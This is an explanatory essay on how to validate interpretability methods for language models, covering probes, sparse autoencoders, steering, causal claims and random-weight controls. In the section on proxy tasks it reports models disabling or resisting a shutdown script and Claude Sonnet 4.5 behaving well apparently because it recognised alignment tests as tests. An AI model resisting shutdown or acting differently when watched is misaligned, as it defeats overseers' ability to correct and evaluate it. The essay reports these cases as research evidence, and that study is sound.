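# Choosing validation tasks for interpretability methods in modern language models

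## Interpretability methods and what it means to validate one

An interpretability method is a procedure that produces an explanation of what a language model wrote or what it represented internally while writing. The explanation may be a heat map over the words of a prompt, a diagram of connected parts inside the model or a paragraph of English. Developers use these methods to find the causes of errors, and auditors use them to look for behaviour that a model's answers do not reveal. A validation task has a measurable outcome that helps determine whether a method does what its makers claim. The target model is the model under study.

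### How a language model produces a word

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token of the prompt and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Most current models use a layer design called the transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the layers as reading from and adding to a shared channel, the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ computes

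$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ holds the activations after layer $\ell$, one vector for each token. The attention module, Attn, moves information between positions, so that the vector for "it" can pick up information from the noun that "it" stands for. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, $L$, the model multiplies the activation of the final token by an output matrix $W_U$. This gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

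$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, h_L).$$

Software then picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Anyone with the model's weights can read or overwrite every number in this process. Researchers call this white-box access, as opposed to black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs. But the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent, and the methods below are different ways of adding such labels.

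### What the main families of method put out

Attribution methods score each input token or internal component by how much it contributed to an output. The scores are usually shown as a heat map. In a film review that the model judged negative, "tedious" might score high and "the" close to zero. LIME, a well-known example, gets its scores from a simpler surrogate model. Input scores show which words mattered but not what the model did with them, and Barez and colleagues add that different attribution methods can score the same prediction quite differently.

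A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. For example, the probe can learn a vector $w$ and an offset $b$ from labelled sentences so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ estimates the probability that a sentence's subject is plural, where $h$ is the activation and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. High accuracy means the information is present in the activation, but the model may not use it.

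The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate activation, $W_U h_\ell$, to produce a ranked list of tokens for each layer, which is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. In an illustration by Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model receives the sequence A B C A B, where the natural next token is C. C enters the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and ranks first at the end. The method can miss information in middle layers, which may hold it in a format that the output matrix does not fit. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, and the newer Jacobian lens decodes an activation by its average effect on later outputs.

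Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) respond to a different difficulty, which is that single neurons often react to several unrelated concepts. An SAE rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

with only a few of the weights $\alpha_i$ above zero out of thousands or millions. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to find. A person, or another language model, inspects the texts on which a feature is active and writes a label for it afterwards. An SAE explanation therefore contains two claims that can fail separately: that the features rebuild the activation well, and that the labels are right. A label that fits one body of text may fail on another, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes.

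A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a behaviour. The standard example explains how a model predicts C after the sequence A B C A B. One attention head copies information about each token into the next position. A head in a later layer can then attend to the position after the earlier B, which holds C, and raise the probability of C.

With steering, a researcher adds a vector to the activations during generation, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, and reads the text the model then writes. Steering is a way to control the model's output, and it also serves as an explanation when the researcher claims that $v$ is how the model represents some concept, such as refusal. That claim is stronger than it looks because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a direction that turns refusal on and off may be one of several representations of refusal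 in the same model.

Natural-language explanations come in two kinds. A self-explanation is the model's own answer when a user asks why it gave an output, and it needs only black-box access. The other kind translates activations into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder in which one language model writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, and a second tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$ alone. Training reduces the error $\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$, where AR is the rebuilding model. This objective does not directly reward truth, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions include false statements about the text the target model was reading.

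### The missing answer key

We can test a spam filter by comparing its output with labels that people have already given the messages. Most explanations of a language model have no such reference answers, and it is unclear who could write them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, because if they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation.

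Some datasets contain human explanations. In HateXplain, annotators highlighted the words that justified their decision about a post. But those highlights show why a person would reach that decision, and a model may reach the same one from a spurious cue. A method that correctly reports the cue will then score badly against the annotators. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a method should explain a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones, and human reasons for the right answer can't be used to check explanations of wrong ones. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that free-text explanations lack even this imperfect reference.

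Testers therefore have to work indirectly, by deriving a measurable prediction from the explanation and checking it. For instance, if an explanation carries information about a model, readers should predict the model's other answers better with it than without it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies this idea to self-explanations, with other language models as the readers.

Indirect tests are harder to interpret than comparison with an answer key. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. When validation fails, the description may be wrong, or the researcher may have split the network into the wrong parts.

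### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties that authors often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a simple case in which a model's explanation is plausible but does not match its computation. Researchers traced the internal steps by which Anthropic's model Claude adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, with the carried 1. That explanation is highly plausible because it is a correct way to add, but it does not match the steps they traced. Anthropic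 suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn separately how to do arithmetic internally.

The conclusion that Claude's account is unfaithful rests on another interpretability method, tracing, which also needs validation. Anthropic warns that its tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools.

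How would one measure faithfulness? Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests that researchers were using, none of which they fully endorse:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method then fails if it explains two identically behaving models differently.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method then fails if its explanation changes when the input and output barely do.
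- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Deleting the words that a heat map marks as important should then change the decision.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that all of these are poorly suited to modern language models, at least for testing self-explanations. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change an answer. A model may also keep predicting a sentiment after the tester deletes every word that expresses one.

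Some of these objections are more serious than others. Variation between runs mostly adds computation, because a tester can average over many runs or, with white-box access, compare probabilities directly. Sensitivity to commas is a harder problem. If changing a comma changes the model's reasoning, a faithful explanation should change too, so the test cannot distinguish an unstable method from an unstable model. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that when deleting words leaves the answer unchanged, this can count against an explanation that named those words.

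Whether a method gives the same explanation for models with identical predictions is a poor test of white-box methods. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with the same outputs can run very different computations, one relying on a robust rule and the other on a shortcut. A white-box method that explains the two differently may be right, and much of the interest in looking inside models depends on this possibility.

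Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will be strictly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so one can always find an input on which it is wrong. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space. Researchers should therefore always report which model and kind of input a test result covers.

### Three questions that papers run together

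Validating an explanation can mean checking whether it is true of the model, whether a person can understand it, or whether it helps with a task. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) gives a criterion for each. To test whether an explanation is true, a tester intervenes on the components it names and checks that the target computation changes as predicted while unrelated behaviour stays the same. An explanation is understandable if its intended audience can make sense of it, and useful if it helps people do their task better or faster.

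Whether an explanation is true, useful, easy to understand or plausible are separate questions. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a report that layers 7 and 9 interact, which may be true but of no use to a developer. Claude's explanation that it adds numbers by carrying the 1 is easy to understand but apparently false. Understanding an explanation also differs from finding it plausible, although researchers often measure the two together. For example, a doctor can fully understand an explanation and reject it for that reason.

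An explanation can be useful without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the odd ones and make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answers.

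Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems to contradict this. I think the two positions are compatible. In the imagined system, the user benefits by relying on a correlation between nice-looking highlights and correct answers, but that correlation isn't guaranteed to hold for a new kind of input.

A doctor who reads a model's explanation as an argument and checks it against the patient's records relies on the evidence in those records. The explanation does not need to describe the model's computation for this use.

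Authors often leave the question about understanding untested. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched titles and abstracts and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 contained terms for testing with people, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) reported a human study. The search misses human studies mentioned only in the body of a paper, and it covers all of machine learning, not just language models. Still, they note that a tenfold undercount would only raise the share to 7%. Many of the studies they found asked participants little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable, which is closer to a test of plausibility than of understanding.

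The question about truth also has several parts. Barez and colleagues score methods on whether attributions match measured causal effects, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable the explanation is across random seeds and rewordings, and whether the components it names are necessary, sufficient and specific. A method can do well on one and badly on another. The table lists the main types of test and what a good score on each does not establish.

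| Test family | What it measures | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | How fluent an explanation or a steered output reads, and how plausible people find an explanation | Whether the explanation is true of the model |
| Prediction tests | Whether people or other models predict the target model's answers better with the explanation than without it | Whether the explanation describes the internal computation or only the behaviour |
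| Syntactic tests | Whether a method picks up a known grammatical difference between two nearly identical sentences, such as a singular or plural subject | Whether it works for concepts without agreed labels, such as deception |
| Causal interventions | Whether changing the named components changes the output as the explanation predicts | Whether people can understand the explanation, and whether other components can do the same work |
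| Planted behaviour | Whether a method uncovers a behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model | Whether behaviour that arises in ordinary training looks the same inside |
| Automated audits | Whether a language model that investigates the target finds more when it has the method as a tool | Whether human investigators would gain as much |
| Monitoring and release checks | Detection rates, false alarms and costs under conditions close to real use | Why the model behaves as it does, and failures of a kind absent from the test data |

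## Choosing a test from the claim and the intended use

Every family of tests leaves something untested, so it helps to decide what to check before deciding how. A tester can do this by writing the claim as a sentence that could be false, then picking the experiment most likely to show that it is false. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) states the underlying principle that an evaluation should match the contribution the researchers claim.

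The claim "this SAE feature is about deception" could mean that the feature is active on texts about deception, that it makes the model deceive people, or that an auditor who watches it will catch more lies. Each meaning needs a different experiment, and the feature could pass any one of them and fail the others.

### What each kind of claim needs

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a model's internals using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates questions about correlation, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case under different conditions. The paper's running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

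The weakest claim is that information about refusal is present in a layer. To support it, a tester records the activation $h$ for many prompts, notes whether the model refused ($y$), and shows that knowing $h$ helps to predict $y$ on new prompts:

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y).$$

Probe accuracy is evidence of this kind. So is the usual score for an SAE feature's label, which measures how well the label predicts the texts on which the feature is active. In both cases the tester only observes the model, so refusal might still depend on something an earlier layer computes that can be detected in $h$ but affects the output by another route.

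A claim that a component causes refusal requires changing the component. The tester overwrites its activation with some other value $\tilde h$, lets the rest of the computation run as usual, and compares the results:

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h)) \neq p(y).$$

Activation patching, steering and ablation (switching a component off) all give evidence of this kind. A positive result means this change, at this place, alters how often the model refuses the tested prompts. Other components may be able to play the same role, so the result does not show that this one is necessary. A steering vector may also mix several concepts.

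Some claims are about a single case. Suppose a user gets a harmful answer with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusal, and a researcher says that the model would have refused if its layer-5 activation had been different. An average over many prompts can't settle this, because an edit that raises the overall refusal rate may not change the response to this prompt. Joshi and colleagues argue that a proper answer needs a causal model of what stays fixed while the activation changes, and that ordinary patching doesn't have one.

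That standard is probably easier to meet for language models than for patients in a drug trial, because a tester with white-box access can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and make the edit. It becomes hard to meet again when the claim covers untested edits, or a change that nobody can specify as a vector, such as "if the model had not recognised the request as harmful". The best available check is to write down what the explanation predicts for a set of new edits before running them.

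A claim that a method helps someone do a job is about people or the systems they run. Testing it requires comparing how well the job is done with and without the method, and no measurement inside the model can replace this comparison. Because the claim is causal, the study should randomly assign who gets the method. Otherwise the most skilled people may choose to use it, and their skill will look like a benefit of the method.

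Correlational evidence is enough for some uses. A company that uses a probe to flag dangerous requests claims only that high scores correlate with danger in its own traffic. Correlation in the test data supports that claim as long as the traffic resembles that data. Joshi and colleagues cite a paper on production probes for Google's Gemini as an example of careful wording, because it reports where the probes fail to generalise and makes no claims about how Gemini works internally.

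### Where claims outrun the evidence

Joshi and colleagues list seven ways researchers conclude more than their experiments support. The table pairs each one with an experiment that could show that the conclusion is wrong.

| What the experiment found | What people often conclude | What could refute the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read a concept from the activations | The model computes with the concept | Changing the activation along the probe's direction leaves the output the same |
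| A feature and a behaviour occur together | The feature brings about the behaviour | Swapping the feature's value between inputs leaves the behaviour the same |
| A circuit reproduces a behaviour | It is the only circuit for that behaviour | A search finds a different circuit that does as well |
| Patching a component changes the output | The model needs that component | The behaviour survives when the tester removes it |
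| A word strongly affects one output | The word matters in general | The effect disappears on average over a stated set of inputs |
| A probe finds one best direction for a concept | The concept lies along a single direction | Probes trained on other datasets find other directions that work |
| An SAE rebuilds activations accurately | The SAE has found the model's own concepts | A second SAE rebuilds them as well with different features |

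To see how common such leaps are, Joshi and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 label 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of them, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. Most often, researchers had patched a component and then described the result as "the circuit" or said what the component "encodes".

The exact share is uncertain, since seven models applying the same instructions produced estimates from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues also stress that they measured wording, not whether the findings are right. In their labelling instructions, "encodes" counts as one of the strongest claims, but in the checklist for authors at the end of the paper, it counts as a claim about correlation. Stating the measured quantity is therefore safer than relying on a verb such as "encodes".

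The checklist asks authors to write down:

- the exact quantity they measured, such as a probe's accuracy for plural subjects at layer 8
- the kind of evidence their method gives, and the kind their claim needs
- the alternative explanations they have not ruled out
- the conditions they varied, such as prompt templates and random seeds
- the models and tasks the claim covers, and no others.

If the claim needs stronger evidence than the method gives, the authors can run another experiment or weaken the claim.

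### A probe result reported as a cause

In an illustration by Joshi and colleagues, a researcher trains a probe on layer-12 activations to separate positive from negative texts, and the probe correctly classifies 92% of held-out texts. Suppose the texts are film reviews and the researcher writes that the model decides at layer 12 whether a review is positive.

The 92% is evidence only that a classifier can read sentiment from layer 12. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found no correlation between how easily a probe could extract a property and how much the model relied on it.

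To test the causal claim, the researcher can ask the model whether a review is positive and edit the activation while it answers. Let $w$ be the direction that the probe learned, $h$ the activation for a positive review and $h^*$ the activation for a negative one. The edit

$$h' = h + \frac{w \cdot h^* - w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

gives $h'$ the same probe score as the negative review, since $w \cdot h' = w \cdot h^*$, and changes nothing at right angles to $w$.

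If the model still answers "positive" across many such pairs, the claim fails for this direction at this layer. The model may still use sentiment through another direction, because many equally accurate probes can point in different directions. If the answers flip, the researcher can write that changing this direction at layer 12 changes the model's answers on these reviews. "Decides at layer 12" would still be too strong, because layer 12 may only carry forward a result computed in earlier layers.

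Even after a successful intervention, a neuron's label can remain uncertain. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and chooses the masculine "el doctor". One neuron controls the choice of "el". In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might respond to the profession, which would mean the model infers gender from a job. Or it might respond to mentions of men, in which case its role in choosing "el" would not indicate bias.

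On sentences like those in the training data, both interpretations predict the same activations and the same effect from switching the neuron off. A tester has to find inputs for which the predictions differ, such as sentences about a female doctor or a male nurse.

Lee and colleagues draw three requirements from cases like this. An interpretability claim should be falsifiable, reproducible across runs and on data unlike the original, and able to predict what the model will do on untried inputs. They rate SAEs, probes, attention maps and concept bottleneck models (which reach their answers through human-defined concepts) against these requirements and find that none clearly meets all three. They give no scoring procedure, so the ratings are better read as expert judgement than as measurements.

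### When a test needs people

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use, which helps a tester decide whether to recruit people.

Application-grounded evaluation uses the real task and the people who do it. In an example from *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), doctors make diagnoses with the system's help, and their results are compared against a reasonable baseline. One possible baseline, described in *Explain To Decide* (2023), is how much explanations written by people help others do the same task.

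Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simpler task. *Explain To Decide* lists three standard forms. In binary forced choice, participants pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output.

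Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal property as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, instead of testing the explanation on people. For example, a researcher who accepts that people can follow decision trees might measure how small a tree is.

The closer a test is to real use, the more time and effort it takes. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language, reported that researchers rarely ran application-grounded tests because they take time and apply to only one application. Functionally grounded tests take less effort. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) quotes Doshi-Velez and Kim as considering them most appropriate for kinds of model that researchers have already validated. They are also accepted when a method is still in development or when an experiment on people would be unethical. In those cases, a good score can justify more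 work on the method, but it does not show that anyone will benefit.

The meaning of "functionally grounded" has also shifted. For Doshi-Velez and Kim, a functionally grounded test measures a stand-in for how interpretable something is to people. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* uses the term for tests of faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects the model. A small decision tree fitted to a language model's answers could do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. Readers should therefore check what a functionally grounded test measured.

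Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed a long-term way to find good stand-ins. Researchers would build a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. They would then look for hidden factors that explain the pattern, such as how much expertise a task requires.

### Five dimensions for white-box methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme says little about what to measure inside a language model. The criteria of Barez and colleagues listed earlier are more specific. They make up four of five dimensions, and the fifth is human interpretability. Most of the framework builds on one quantity, the effect of an intervention. Let $S$ be a set of components, $x$ an input, and $M$ a score for how strongly the model $f$ shows the behaviour. The effect of replacing the activations of $S$ with reference values $\tilde h_S$ is

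$$s(S,x) = M(f(x)) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big).$$

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the measured effects? | Correlation between the scores and $s(S,x)$ |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the named components account for? | Share of inputs on which the effect exceeds a chosen threshold |
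| Stability | Does the finding survive new random seeds, settings and paraphrases? | Similarity of the features found in separate runs |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance lost when the tester removes them |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand the explanation and use it? | Gain in correct predictions when people see the explanation |

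Using only one measure per dimension can be misleading. If a method's importance scores are always twice the true effects, their correlation with the effects is 1, even though every score is wrong by 100%. Barez and colleagues therefore also propose measuring the average difference between score and effect, which would reveal the error.

Completeness scores raise the question of how much is enough. For SAEs, a common measure replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and computes the share of performance that survives:

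$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}},$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error, or loss, and "ablated" means that the tester blanked the activations out. With invented losses of 3.0 for the original model, 3.4 with the reconstruction and 7.0 after ablation, the recovered share is $(3.4 - 7.0)/(3.0 - 7.0) = 0.9$. That sounds good, but the missing tenth could be unimportant detail or the one behaviour an auditor is looking for.

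Barez and colleagues want testers to define the model and behaviour, choose baselines, repeat the analysis under varied settings, measure all five dimensions and publish failures. They admit that the thresholds may have no theoretical basis and that the full programme may take too many resources for large studies. A tester with a limited budget can use the claim to set priorities. Stability and coverage matter most for a probe in a monitoring system, while causal validity matters most for a claimed circuit. An explanation for doctors needs testing with doctors, since Barez and colleagues warn that other experts may not understand what interpretability researchers find clear.

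### The dispute over proxy tasks

The five dimensions mostly measure how good an account of the model is. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team argued that this is the wrong thing to optimise. The team had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. It now recommends that researchers name the goal they care about, usually some part of making advanced AI safe, and choose a proxy task that gives measurable feedback on today's models. A proxy is good if success on it would change the researchers' minds about their progress towards the goal.

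The argument draws on the team's work improving SAEs during much of 2024. Reconstruction scores went up, but nobody could say what level of error would be acceptable or what an SAE with that error would be useful for. The team learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built on a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team then made SAE research a lower priority, although it still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

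The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't use the model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down. This looked like self-preservation. After reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers hypothesized more simply that it disabled the script because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

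One objection is that a proxy drifts away from the goal once people optimise for it. DeepMind's team accepts this and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real deception. The team advises researchers to keep trying to break their own proxies and to replace any that stop tracking the goal. That is sensible, but it doesn't explain how they would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the goal, since the goal usually concerns future models that nobody can test yet.

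*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, raises a different objection. Researchers who study model internals must do extra work that black-box methods don't require, yet their results compete with results from those methods. The projects that survive will be those that improved a metric, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The post cites natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English and sometimes add false statements. Their developers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description.

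The post has no data on which projects survive, so its prediction is hard to assess. DeepMind's team responds to this kind of worry by arguing that a proxy task can test understanding. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it, or predict the result of an intervention before running it. A proxy task could also measure how much the false statements in those English descriptions mislead an auditor.

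The most important objection for choosing a test is Joshi and colleagues' argument that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also produce success on the proxy but failure at the real goal. In an example that DeepMind's team itself relies on, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on a set of alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

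If the vector represents only the model's recognition that it is being tested, then 8% is a better estimate of how often the model misbehaves when it takes a situation to be real. If the vector also represents something that restrains bad behaviour, subtracting it may have caused the misbehaviour. DeepMind's team mentions this possibility and considers it unlikely. Both explanations predict the same rise, but subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size would help distinguish them, as would making the tests more realistic without changing the activations.

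Joshi and colleagues count the failure of SAE probes on unfamiliar data as support for their view, because the training data did not determine which features would carry over. But a proxy task exposed this failure, and they concede that nobody has yet shown that their framework can predict such failures in advance. The two positions are reasonably compatible in practice, since a tester can use a proxy task and add a second set of inputs on which the rival explanations predict different results.

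### The call for actionable research

Orgad and colleagues share DeepMind's concern with outcomes but accept a wider range of goals, including better performance and better decisions by users. They call a piece of interpretability research actionable if its findings guide actions whose purpose lies outside interpretability, and they rate it on how precisely it specifies the action and how well it has demonstrated the benefit. Their checklist asks researchers to:

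1. define the problem that the work should eventually solve
2. identify who will act on the findings
3. propose concrete actions
4. carry out the action and measure its effects
5. use large models and realistic data
6. judge success by whether the method beats standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, works in other settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact and gives its audience useful explanations.

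The choice of test also depends on the intended use. A developer who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know which components to change, so the natural test is to intervene on those components. Someone deciding whether to trust a single answer needs an explanation in everyday terms, and the test is whether it helps them make better decisions.

The computer scientist David Bau defends curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful findings. Orgad and colleagues don't dispute this and say exploratory work needs no immediate application. DeepMind's team also wants part of the field to continue such work, but suggests that researchers stop after a fixed period, often about two weeks, and check whether their findings help with any measurable task.

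Orgad and colleagues' definition of actionability counts an action only if people would not have taken it without the finding. If a developer reads a circuit analysis and then retrains the model on better data, the retraining counts only if the developer would not have done it anyway.

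## Baselines and null controls that every test needs

A test score needs a comparison. A probe accuracy of 90% may be impressive or worthless, depending on how well the same probe does in a setting where there is nothing to find. A null control runs the method in such a setting, while a baseline attempts the original task with a simpler method.

### Run the method on random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. The equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper collects cases in which researchers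 ran a method on such a network and still got a plausible explanation:

- Attribution heat maps can look just as sensible after someone randomises the weights.
- Probes recover information from random networks with high accuracy.
- SAEs find features that seem to have clear meanings.
- Circuit searches on toy models turn up many incompatible circuits, even in random networks.
- Causal abstraction, which matches a network's internals to a proposed algorithm, can in general find a match in a random network.

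The last two methods intervene on the network, so intervening doesn't remove the need for a control.

The remedy is to make $B$ randomised copies of the model, run the whole method on each, and count how often a copy scores at least as well as the real model. With $T$ for the score,

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random copies match the real model, $\hat p = 4/101$, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get $\hat p$ below 0.05 if none of them matches the real model.

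*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers. The control measures how much the trained layers add, so the other layers may still contain the information. Much of it is already in the vectors for the individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

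Testers can choose what to randomise. In a third experiment, on whether Pythia-160M represents where places are, the random copies kept the trained word vectors. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this figure to about 38% by the final layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Testers can also randomise one block of layers, rotate the activations at random or use a checkpoint from early in training. These controls test different things, so authors should report which one they used.

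### SAEs on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

1. the trained model
2. a copy with all weights replaced by noise of the same mean and variance
3. the same, but with the trained word vectors kept
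4. the model as it was before training began
5. the trained model with fresh noise in place of every word vector, so that even two uses of the same word looked different.

Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens of text. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote labels for 100 features per SAE. It was then given texts with some tokens marked, and used each label to judge whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

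In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with fresh noise scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructs activations were also often similar for these two versions.

One feature from a randomised model had a label about tasks, responsibilities and jobs in professional settings, but the only active word in its top examples was "tasks". A random network still gives each word a recognisable vector, so an SAE can find single-word features in it, and those are easy to label.

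Heap and colleagues agree that SAEs may still find learned features in trained models. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, and some of these broad features had accurate labels. The randomised models lacked such features. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work in which label scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers, and a study of chess models in which SAEs found much more structure after training. They doubt that the chess result carries over to language, where many concepts, like many words, are rare.

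This defence applies to SAEs but not to the average label score. A paper whose only evidence of learned features is a high average score needs to report the average for a randomised copy of the model too. It should also report how many features respond to more than one word.

### Train the probe on arbitrary labels

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. In their main example, a probe labels each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they give every word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it fixed, so that "dog" might always be a verb. They train a second probe of the same design on these labels. The model has no reason to represent them, so the probe has to memorise which word has which label. Then

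$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost identically on the real labels, yet the large one can memorise nearly everything. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first.

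Suppose a tester trains a probe to classify whether a noun is the subject of its sentence. Half the test cases are subjects, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The probe gets 90% on the real labels and 85% on arbitrary labels fixed for each noun, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, is 5 points. The 85% shows that the probe can memorise a label for most nouns. Some of its accuracy on the real labels may therefore come from memorisation too, for instance if "author" is usually a subject in the training data.

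The model may contribute more than 5 points, because the control measures what the probe could do by memorising, and the probe may have solved the real task in another way. The tester can check by giving each noun its most frequent label from the training data, without using a probe. If this gets 70%, the probe's other 20 points must come from something beyond the noun.

The next step is to try a smaller probe. If a linear probe gets 89% on the real labels and 60% on the arbitrary ones, selectivity rises to 29 points, and the claim that the layer holds the information is much better supported. If accuracy on the real labels falls to 70%, either the larger probe had learned much of the task itself or the model stores the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. On a small test set, the original 5-point gap could also be due to chance.

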